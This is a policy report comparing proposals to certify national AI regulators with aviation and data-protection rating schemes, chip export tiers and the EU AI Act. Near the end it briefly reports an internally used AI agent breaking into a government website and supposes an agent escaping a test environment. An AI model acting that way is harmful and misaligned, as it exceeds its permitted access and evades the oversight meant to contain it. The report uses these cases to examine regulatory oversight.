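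An invented example shows how this could work and how it could fail. A small certified country does $10 billion of AI trade a year with other members, including $6 billion with one large market. It could do another $5 billion with uncertified countries. If it left, it would gain $5 billion and lose $10 billion, so it stays. Then the large market leaves and loses its certificate, and the small country has to cut off that trade as well:

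trade if it stays: 10 − 6 = $4 billion

trade if it leaves: 5 + 6 = $11 billion

The rule that had kept the small country in the system now gives it a reason to leave. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of any one of a few key markets might set off such a cascade. The system could then revert to its basic version or collapse. They also expect the stronger version to need more political will at the start, although they say that similar requirements have worked in shipping.

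Other researchers have identified the same problem with chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that shared export controls seem difficult to protect against a member that later decides to break the agreement. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would let members buy chips but restrict sales of chip-making equipment more tightly, because a country could join, build its own chip industry and then withdraw.

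Aviation avoids this kind of cascade because the EU does not have to ban a country's airlines when the FAA downgrades that country. If the United States abandoned IASA, the EU could keep its list unchanged.

### What the proposal takes from aviation

Trager and colleagues write that the FAA can prohibit a deficient country's airlines from operating in the United States. The law allows this, but a Category 2 rating mainly stops those airlines from expanding their service there. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose is closer to the EU list. Their proposal describes no intermediate penalty like the freeze on Mexican airlines, so members might hesitate to fail a country whose AI products they already used.

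ICAO also differs from the proposed organisation because it lets each government decide how to respond to poor safety oversight. This is why Thailand could fail the FAA's assessment in 2015 without the EU banning its airlines. A single IAIO certificate with automatic consequences would be clearer for companies, but it would give powerful members more reason to interfere in each certification decision.

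As evidence that such systems work, the proposal cites a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Flying clearly became much safer, but the figures are weak evidence for the effect of conditional market access, since IASA began 48 years into that 75-year period.

Their figures for money laundering are more relevant, because FATF publicly lists countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. This suggests pressure can change rules, though the authors concede that it is hard to tell whether criminals now launder less money.

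They also cite Kyrgyzstan as a country that came closer to meeting the standards with international help. After an ICAO audit in 2016, experts from ICAO and four countries helped its authorities resolve a significant safety concern. Yet the EU ban lasted until 2026, so this help alone did not restore access to the European market.

The paper expects that some countries may run their own assessments alongside the IAIO's, as the FAA does alongside ICAO's. A country with leading AI companies might know of a danger that it did not want to explain to foreign officials, and could check for it in its own assessments. It could also demand to inspect foreign companies directly as a condition of trade. The paper warns that this would be controversial and could make an IAIO certificate less valuable. Ordinary national assessments could have the same effect. If the United States could reject a country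 that the IAIO had certified, that country would probably give more weight to the US assessment than to the IAIO's.

### Whether trade law would allow it

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from banning imports or treating one member's products worse than another's. In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that their system would probably still be lawful. They rely on exceptions in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Both agreements let governments restrict trade when necessary to protect life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a cover for protectionism. Both also let governments protect their essential security interests.

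To decide whether a restriction is "necessary", WTO panels consider how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. The paper argues that the danger from AI easily satisfies the first test, and that the other results would depend on how governments designed the controls. It also argues that internationally agreed standards would probably help. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade encourages governments to base technical rules on such standards, which the IAIO could supply.

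The biggest weakness in this argument is probably that a milder alternative exists. An importing country could test each AI product and admit the safe ones, wherever they came from, much as the EU exempted Garuda while it banned most other Indonesian airlines. Supporters could answer that testing the finished product does not reveal whether thieves could steal the model or whether the company is training something more dangerous. But that answer depends on how the company behaves at home, and the proposal says only that the exceptions "arguably" cover how a product is made.

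A WTO dispute over shrimp is a useful precedent. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998, the Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim under an exception for conservation, but ruled against the way the United States had applied the ban. The United States had in effect required other countries to copy its programme, and had negotiated seriously with some of them but not others. In 2001, the Appellate Body upheld a revised version that accepted programmes of comparable effectiveness. A country can therefore make imports conditional on foreign regulation, but it has to be flexible about how other countries regulate and treat them fairly.

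Two of the proposal's other legal arguments look weaker. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade defines an international body as one open to at least all WTO members, so standards set by a small group of countries might not count as international. The GATT security clause that the proposal cites covers action "in time of war or other emergency in international relations", which may not describe an ordinary dispute over AI regulation.

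It is also debatable, as the proposal acknowledges, whether existing trade law covers AI. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* argues that current rules prohibit many of the trade measures governments might use to protect jobs from AI, or leave their legality unclear. Safety measures are more likely to be allowed, because the exceptions to these rules mention life and health but not employment.

### Smaller clubs and control of chips

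Trager and colleagues also discuss a club of friendly countries as an alternative. It could start sooner and share secrets more easily, but outsiders would have less reason to regard its rules as legitimate. They think a club could also exist alongside a global organisation and apply stricter standards.

Two later plans would build such a club around the supply of chips. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only countries that complied with the agency's rules could import large numbers of advanced chips. The agency would monitor companies and data centres as well as national rules, and might eventually carry out its own inspections. This could reveal cheating that a government wanted to hide, but it would increase the risk to trade secrets.

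Chips are easier to control than finished AI products. Belfield writes that many steps in their production depend on one to three companies, with the key suppliers in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These governments could therefore enforce the agreement without tracing the software in every imported product. They could also act before a company trained a dangerous model. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long.

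Belfield acknowledges that the plan would encourage smuggling and efforts to build rival chip industries. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent losing access, and China would probably not be a member at first. If China learned to make enough advanced chips itself, it could supply others, and the threat of losing access would be much weaker.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) would add a reward for joining. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with poorer members and cut off countries that did not comply. The benefits could include cheap access to models, computing capacity or cash. This addresses a weakness of the aviation schemes, which offer a poor country little beyond technical help until its airlines can expand abroad. But O'Keefe warns that a country could take the chips or models and then break the agreement. Governments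 might also be lenient with their own leading companies, or start building frontier AI themselves. Governments could do the latter under Trager and colleagues' proposal too, because it exempts military and intelligence systems.

*Chips for Peace* and the IAIO proposal would both let countries keep developing frontier AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of training, track chips and restrict some research. Certifying regulators would not address the concerns of people who think that no regulator can yet make the most powerful systems safe.

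### Objections to international AI rules

Most published criticism concerns international AI rules in general rather than certification. A paper from the American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys. The IAIO's check on enforcement partly answers this, but only weakly if the government under suspicion controls what the assessors see. Belfield's inspections would be a better answer if China agreed to them.

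CCIA (2023), an American trade association for technology companies, warns that a patchwork of market restrictions could stop AI products from spreading, and that established companies abroad have often used restrictions to slow competitors. Common standards would reduce this problem among certified countries but create a new barrier between them and the rest of the world.

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, doubts that a new central institution is the right place to start. Few public bodies have the skill to test frontier AI independently, so governments risk relying on the companies they regulate for evidence. Komaitis would first build up that skill across many connected organisations. The shortage of expertise seems a serious difficulty for certification, because the IAIO would need experts who could judge national regulators, and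 many of those regulators would lack experts too.

### What governments had done by late 2026

No government appears to have adopted the 2023 proposal. The proposal assumed that countries with advanced AI industries would soon license frontier AI, and called for them to agree on the structure of the new system within six months of a global summit. The first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain that November, produced a declaration but no certifying organisation.

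The national licensing systems were also slow to appear. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reported that American and Chinese lawmakers seemed to be retreating from more ambitious rules for large-scale AI because neither government wanted to fall behind the other. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* was still discussing possible designs for an American regulator, including one resembling FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. If the United States had no regulator, the IAIO would have to fail it, and certified countries would then have to give up American AI. Few governments would accept that, just as none could realistically do without the FAA after the 737 MAX crashes.

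An American bill of March 2026 contains one part of the idea, making trade conditional on another country's laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed protective laws. The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to any country without similar protections, including China, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The United States would set the test, with no international body involved. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to advance in either house.

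The American government has also been recruiting partners on AI. Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). The framework is the kind of club Belfield and O'Keefe had in mind, but membership does not appear to depend on how well a country oversees its AI companies.

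Interest in an international institution grew that autumn. In September, leaders of more than 30 countries, most of them European, signed a call led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. According to Komaitis, the call supports common standards and mandatory testing before release, and proposes exploring a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. These would be the first steps towards certification, but the call does not seem to propose banning products from countries that fall short. The same month, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

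Researchers have meanwhile begun to grade countries, but the grades carry no trade penalty. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries into tiers. To reach the top two tiers for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), a country needs both specific rules and evidence of regulatory action. The criteria for cross-border cooperation include joint investigations, decisions about foreign AI providers and market-access arrangements. Counting rules and official actions is easier than carrying out an IASA assessment, but it cannot show whether a regulator would notice a dangerous model.

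## European and American rules that already set conditions on foreign data, AI and chips

The 2023 proposal would have governments restrict trade in AI according to how well other countries regulate it. The EU already takes a similar approach to personal data, but its AI law judges products and companies rather than countries. The United States has sorted countries into groups for exports of AI chips, mainly by how far it trusts them to keep the chips away from China.

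### How the EU rates other countries' privacy protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts sending personal data outside the EU, as when a hospital in Lyon stores patient records on a server in Tokyo. Without this restriction, companies could escape European rules by moving their files abroad. Under Article 45, the European Commission can lift the restriction for a whole country by deciding that the country protects personal data adequately. Companies can then send data there as freely as from France to Germany. The Commission has made these "adequacy decisions" for Japan, South Korea, Argentina, the United Kingdom and about a dozen other countries and territories.

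Before it decides, the Commission must examine the country's privacy laws, the access its police and intelligence services have to the data, and people's ability to enforce their rights in court. It must also check that the country has an effective, independent regulator with enough power to enforce the law. The country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, a test set by the Court of Justice, but its laws do not have to copy the GDPR. The EU's national privacy regulators give an opinion on each decision, and a committee of member states votes on it. The Commission must review the decision at least every four years, and can suspend or repeal it if protection gets worse.

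The EU's adequacy decision is the closest existing parallel to IASA, because the Commission judges a foreign state's laws and how its regulator enforces them. But states must normally accept each other's aviation certificates, whereas personal data may generally leave the EU only if the Commission has approved the destination country or if the company sending the data has arranged another safeguard. Companies usually use standard contractual clauses, in which the foreign recipient promises to protect the data. An Indian software company can sign these clauses even though India has no adequacy decision, whereas a Mexican airline could do nothing by itself about Mexico's Category 2 rating.

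South Korea reorganised its privacy regulator partly to get an adequacy decision from the EU. Early talks stalled, largely because the regulator lacked independence and enforcement powers. A legal reform in 2020 gave it both, and the EU granted the decision in December 2021. Korea also pursued the reform because it wanted clearer rules for its own data industry. Nepal, by contrast, has failed to make this kind of change to its aviation authority.

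### The two Schrems judgments

In 2013, the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending his data from Ireland to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it. The regulator refused to investigate because in 2000 the European Commission had approved an arrangement called Safe Harbour. American companies that joined it promised to follow privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, could take action against any that did not.

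The Court of Justice annulled the approval in October 2015 because the Commission had never properly found that American law itself protected the data. American national security law overrode the companies' promises whenever the two conflicted, and Europeans had no legal remedy against surveillance. The Court also held that national regulators must examine complaints like Schrems's even when the Commission has approved a country, although only the Court can strike down the approval.

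In 2016, the Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, which included an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The Court annulled that approval too, in July 2020, with immediate effect. It found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

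Companies could still use the standard clauses, but they now had to check whether the law of the destination country allowed the recipient to comply with them. A contract could therefore no longer fully make up for the failings of the recipient's government. In May 2023, the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion for relying on clauses that could not protect Europeans from American surveillance.

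American officials have long complained of a double standard, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The Court has also limited some surveillance by member states, such as orders that telephone companies keep everyone's records. But the Commission does not have to certify France's intelligence services before a German company can send data to Paris.

In the Schrems cases, an individual twice persuaded a court that the Commission had been too lenient with the United States. Neither aviation scheme seems to have a similar check. An air passenger would find it very hard to challenge a generous IASA rating or an airline's absence from the EU Air Safety List.

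### The American data arrangement in 2026

After the Court's rulings, the Commission approved a third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. President Biden had issued an order that limited surveillance and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* points out that this "court" belongs to the executive branch and that a president can change the order at any time. noyb, whose honorary chair is Schrems, is preparing another challenge, so it is a party to the dispute. The EU's General Court nevertheless upheld the framework on 3 September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought the case, appealed.

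On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the FTC without cause. The European Commission's 2023 decision had relied on the FTC's independence, and EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection. In July, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, urged the Commission to review the framework.

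EU and US officials said in November that the Data Privacy Framework was safe, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework for the US Department of Commerce, said that the FTC still had the power and the duty to enforce companies' promises. The Commission's Louisa Klingvall said that the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data, and that the Commission's assessment was continuing. Both governments have good reason to defend the framework, because more than 3,700 organisations take part.

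Greenstein seems to overlook that EU law also requires the regulator to be independent, even though one whose members the president can dismiss may still do good work. The Commission has kept Nepal's airlines out for years, partly because of doubts about the independence of the country's aviation authority. Nepal has other serious safety problems, so the cases differ, but the Commission has been noticeably more patient with the United States. The Court of Justice had not ruled on Latombe's appeal by mid-November.

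Even this arrangement covers only American organisations that join it and promise to follow its principles. The Commission had to assess the American legal system, but in effect it has approved a group of companies within that system.

### What the AI Act requires of foreign companies

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, applies to any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It also applies to foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output. For example, a bank in Madrid could not avoid the rules by paying a firm in India to rank job applicants with AI and send back the list.

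A foreign company that supplies a general-purpose model must appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The representative keeps the model's technical documents for ten years and gives them to the Commission's AI Office on request. If it has reason to think the company is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Suppliers of open-source models are exempt unless their models pose a "systemic risk". Similar duties will apply to foreign suppliers of high-risk AI systems. In an aviation case, the Commission would question the airline's home authority as well as the airline, but under the AI Act it can deal with the private representative instead.

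The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The AI Office can demand documents and examine the model itself, including its source code. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the company to fix the model, restrict its availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

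None of these steps requires the Commission to judge the company's home regulator. A model from a country with strict licensing faces the same duties as one from a country with no AI law. The Act therefore resembles the EU's third-country operator authorisation for airlines more than a country-wide ban. Unlike an airline, however, a company needs no permit before releasing a general-purpose model.

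The Act comes closer to judging foreign states in two provisions. An independent body has to check some high-risk systems before they are sold. Article 39 lets bodies in other countries do this if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet European requirements or equivalent ones. Under such an agreement, a laboratory in Tokyo could approve a Japanese product for sale in Europe. The EU would be trusting Japan's testing laboratories, not its supervision of AI companies. The article does not cover approval of general-purpose models. Another article exempts foreign police and courts that use AI while cooperating with European authorities, but only if their country adequately protects fundamental rights.

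One advantage of judging products is that the EU can apply its rules to American models without waiting for the United States to create an AI regulator. But the AI Office would face the same difficulty as the proposed IAIO, since testing a model reveals little about how a company in California or Hangzhou protects it.

### The amended timetable and early enforcement

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people. The main dates are now:

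| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as some forms of social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for suppliers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
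| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as toys, originally due in August 2027 |

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model supplier or ordered a model's withdrawal. It had held those powers for only four months, so this is weak evidence of how strict it will be.

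European regulators have already used privacy law against foreign AI. Italy's regulator forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about a month in 2023, and in January 2025 it ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing DeepSeek's app from their German stores. The commissioner's reasons were that DeepSeek had not shown that China protected users' data to a European standard, and that Chinese authorities had wide powers to obtain it. The objection was therefore based partly on the laws of DeepSeek's home country, which is much closer to IASA's logic than anything in the AI Act's rules for models.

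### How the United States sorted countries for chip exports

In January 2025, during the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three groups, usually called tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Almost unrestricted |
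| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | Limited for each country, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centre operators |
| 3 | China, Russia and others under an American arms embargo, as well as Macau | Usually none |

The rule set limits in "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's computing power. A Tier 2 country could generally import 790 million units from 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, had a rating of 15,824, so the limit was about:

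790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 chips

BIS put countries in Tier 1 if they had measures to prevent the diversion of sensitive technology and were likely to use AI in ways that served American security and foreign policy interests. The quality of a country's AI regulation did not determine its tier. All 27 EU members were subject to the same EU AI Act, but only 10 were in Tier 1. Germany was one of them, while Poland was in Tier 2.

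Parts of the rule did concern safety in a narrower sense. Data centre operators that wanted to exceed the national limits had to meet security standards, and the rule would have controlled exports of the most powerful closed models to make them harder to steal. These conditions applied mostly to companies. A Tier 2 government could get a higher limit by agreeing to American security terms, but it did not get a list of faults to correct to reach Tier 1, unlike Thailand, which got one when it wanted to return to Category 1.

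In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and from American partners and allies. BIS itself said that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Grouping friendly countries such as Switzerland with most of the world caused offence before the rule had blocked any sales.

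### The chip rules in late 2026

BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including the control on exporting models. In the same regulation, it restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and also began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster report that BIS cited the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption.

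The new regulation also covers companies that rent computing power instead of buying chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop such companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, which is about:

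12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 H100 chips

It takes fewer of the newer, faster chips to reach this threshold, and BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centres. Operators that already provided this much computing power to such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so it may still change the details.

Countries still matter under these rules, but mainly because of where their chips might end up and who might use them. Malaysia could create an excellent AI regulator and still face licence requirements if BIS thought smugglers were sending chips from there to China.

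### American conditions on foreign AI developers

The United States has also restricted foreign software because of the state behind it. In June 2024, the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, because the Russian government could force the company to help it. Officials judged Russia as an adversary rather than as a regulator, so Kaspersky could not have solved the problem by persuading Russia to inspect it more thoroughly.

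Several bills in Congress take a similar approach to AI. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of AI technology from China. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced by members of both parties that June, would bar federal agencies from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with some exceptions. In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring companies to join a government testing programme before deploying the most advanced systems in the United States. Like the EU's AI Act, this programme would assess the system itself. None of these bills appears to have become law.

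Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, outlined another plan in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. These measures apply to companies and their models, and none involves rating a foreign regulator. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill comes closer, since its ban on chip exports would depend on other countries' laws.

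### Whether European rules spread without any rating

The EU might influence AI abroad even without judging other governments. In 2012, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European rules through the market. Companies must follow these rules to sell in Europe, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of a product. They may then ask their own governments to adopt similar laws, so that local competitors have the same costs.

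Bradford argues that this happens only if the market is large and its government is able and willing to enforce strict rules. Companies must also be unable to avoid the rules by moving elsewhere, which is why rules that protect consumers spread more easily than taxes on capital. Finally, treating the European market separately must be difficult or expensive.

AI meets the last condition only partly. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a company is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe, so rules about training or safety tests could affect the model everywhere. But a company can easily switch off a feature in one region or delay its release there. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its image-processing Llama models from users in the EU, blaming uncertainty about European regulation, but offered them elsewhere without changing them to suit the EU.

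The evidence from the AI Act's early years is mixed. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code may have changed less than the signatures suggest, because several of these companies had already published their own safety policies. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for high-impact systems and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. These features resemble the EU's, but Korea was working on its law before the EU had finished the AI Act.

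Even a strong Brussels effect would mostly change how companies behave, not how well foreign governments supervise them. A data adequacy decision gives a government a reason to improve its regulator, because all its companies benefit. The AI Act gives governments very little incentive of this kind. If Brazil copied the whole Act and enforced it well, a Brazilian developer would still face the same European checks as a developer from a country with no regulator.

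### American retaliation over European digital rules

The United States has threatened to retaliate against the EU over digital rules that do not assess foreign governments. Most of the dispute concerns digital services taxes and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that places special duties on the largest online platforms. In December 2025, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer complained that European service companies operated freely in the United States while American companies faced unfair rules in Europe (Fortune, 2025). His office threatened fees or restrictions on foreign services and named several European companies that benefited from the American market, including the French AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

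The two sides then tried to negotiate. Greer told Congress in April 2026 that he hoped for "outcomes" from the EU, South Korea and Australia on digital regulation, according to The Korea Times (2026). That month he also said that the United States was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission "for the first time ever". *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), a report by the American think tank ITIF, recommended planning trade measures in case the talks failed. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the United States to impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory.

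On 26 June, President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any European country that taxed American companies' digital services. A Commission spokesperson said the EU would respond quickly and firmly to defend its rights and "regulatory autonomy", the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in *欧盟回应特朗普关税威胁* (惠, 2026).

The Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act on 23 July, less than a month later. USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) called the fine part of an "increasingly aggressive approach" to American technology companies. The next day, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation and predicted that the EU would have to cancel its penalties and pay "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). In November, the United States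 proposed tariffs on the EU and 13 other economies after a separate investigation into excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026).

The charge of discrimination is only partly convincing. Five of the seven companies with special duties under the EU's Digital Markets Act are American, but the others are the Chinese owner of TikTok and the Dutch company Booking. The law selects companies by size and importance, and few European technology companies are large enough to qualify.

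So far, the Commission has kept enforcing its rules despite threats, though perhaps cautiously. Google's fine was about 0.25 per cent of its parent company's 2025 revenue, and the legal maximum is 10 per cent. The AI Act's high-risk rules were delayed partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late, and because more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. American pressure may also have contributed to the delay.

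Withdrawing an American frontier model from Europe would be a much bigger step than fining Google. The Commission could defend the withdrawal more easily with evidence of a specific danger, but Trump's threats against Canadian aircraft suggest he might treat even a genuine safety finding as a trade dispute. The EU could answer American tariffs with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023 that lets it restrict a foreign country's goods, services and investment in response to economic pressure. The EU does not appear to have used the law yet, and restricting American AI or cloud services would hurt the many European companies that depend on them.

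## Applying an aviation-style assessment to AI oversight

A large market that wanted to rate other countries' AI oversight would need something like the FAA's checklist. ICAO's eight critical elements transfer to AI fairly well because they describe the work of a regulator and hardly mention aircraft. It is harder to reproduce the conditions that make an aviation rating effective, such as the ability to keep a foreign product out. An incident in June 2026 is a good test of both the elements and these conditions. An AI agent that OpenAI was using internally, and had not put on sale, broke into an Australian government website.

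### Eight questions about an AI regulator

| Critical element | Question about frontier AI |
|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | Does a law let inspectors examine a model before release, and let the regulator stop its use? |
| 2. Regulations | Are there binding rules on testing, security and internal use, and a quick way to update them? |
| 3. Authority | Does the regulator have its own budget and independence from the companies it supervises? |
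| 4. Staff | Can its staff test a frontier model themselves, and does it pay enough to keep them? |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Do inspectors have written test methods, enough computing power and secure access to models? |
| 6. Approval | Does anyone check a developer before it trains or releases a model? |
| 7. Surveillance | Do inspectors keep checking after release, and do they check models that a company uses only internally? |
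| 8. Resolution | When a company breaks a rule, does the regulator set a deadline, check the fix and punish delay? |

Assessors would have to test a regulator's answers against records, as the FAA does. If a developer had reported that an agent escaped a test environment, the regulator should be able to produce the report, its reply and proof that someone checked the fix, and the developer's own records should match.

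Two of the questions are harder for AI than for aviation. One is staffing, because an AI regulator competes for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world, whereas an aviation authority competes with airlines for inspectors. The other is internal use, which has no real equivalent in aviation because an aircraft kept in its hangar endangers nobody outside it.

### Provisional answers for the United States, the EU and China

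The answers below are based mostly on published rules, which show what a regulator may do and very little about what it does.

| Element | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | State laws, but apparently no federal law on frontier AI | AI Act | Rules for services offered to the public |
| 2. Regulations | Developers write their own safety plans | Detailed duties for general-purpose models | Detailed, but mostly about content |
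| 3. Authority | No national regulator | AI Office, which also promotes European AI | Cyberspace Administration, which answers to the Communist Party |
| 4. Staff | Small federal testing centre | About 125 in 2025, for all its tasks | Assessors would need figures |
| 5. Tools | Tests by agreement with developers | Power to demand access to a model | Standard sets of test questions |
| 6. Approval | None | None for general-purpose models | Registration before public release |
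| 7. Surveillance | Mostly developers' own reports | Enforcement powers only since August 2026 | Power to inspect; assessors would need the records |
| 8. Resolution | Fines of up to $1 million per violation in California | Large fines possible, apparently none yet | Power to suspend services; assessors would need the records |

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that no federal law or regulation applied to systems such as large language models and agents as of October 2025. General laws against fraud and hacking did apply, but they do not create a regulator. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models from developers that agreed to testing. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the center's predecessor in 2024, far less than it costs to train one leading model.

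California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, partly fills the gap. Its frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. An assessor might accept a state regulator in place of a national one, but California's regulator mainly receives documents and does not approve models. In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so a good rating based on California's law might not last.

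The EU has the strongest law of the three but has had little time to show that it enforces that law. Its AI Office also funds research and helps European companies adopt AI, which is a milder version of the conflict of interest in Nepal's aviation authority. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before release.

China is the only one of the three that checks general-purpose models before the public can use them. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, which had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. But the assessment mostly covers content that the government forbids or considers harmful, such as calls to overthrow the state or discrimination, so a model that is good at breaking into computers could still pass.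 The rules also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public.

If one failed element meant Category 2, as it does under IASA, all three would probably fail. This need not discredit the test, since most aviation authorities also failed the FAA's first round. But the FAA could claim to meet the standard itself, whereas if the EU demanded approval before release, it would be asking for something its own law does not require. The assessors could avoid this problem by accepting, instead of a licence, a rule that developers must notify the regulator before release and that the regulator can stop the release.

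### Agreeing on a minimum standard

The aviation schemes rely on five conditions besides the checklist: an agreed minimum standard, oversight that outsiders can inspect, a product that can be kept out of the market, a country that needs that market, and a clear way to regain access.

Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI, and report that companies are unsure which to follow. Governments agree on much less. Australia and more than 20 other countries have called for AI to stay under human direction and control, but the United States and China have not signed, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. That aim is also too general for an assessor to mark a country against.

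A short list of minimum duties still seems achievable. It could require developers to notify their regulator before a very large training run, let outsiders test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents within days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted similar duties when they signed the EU's code of practice, and California's law includes some of them.

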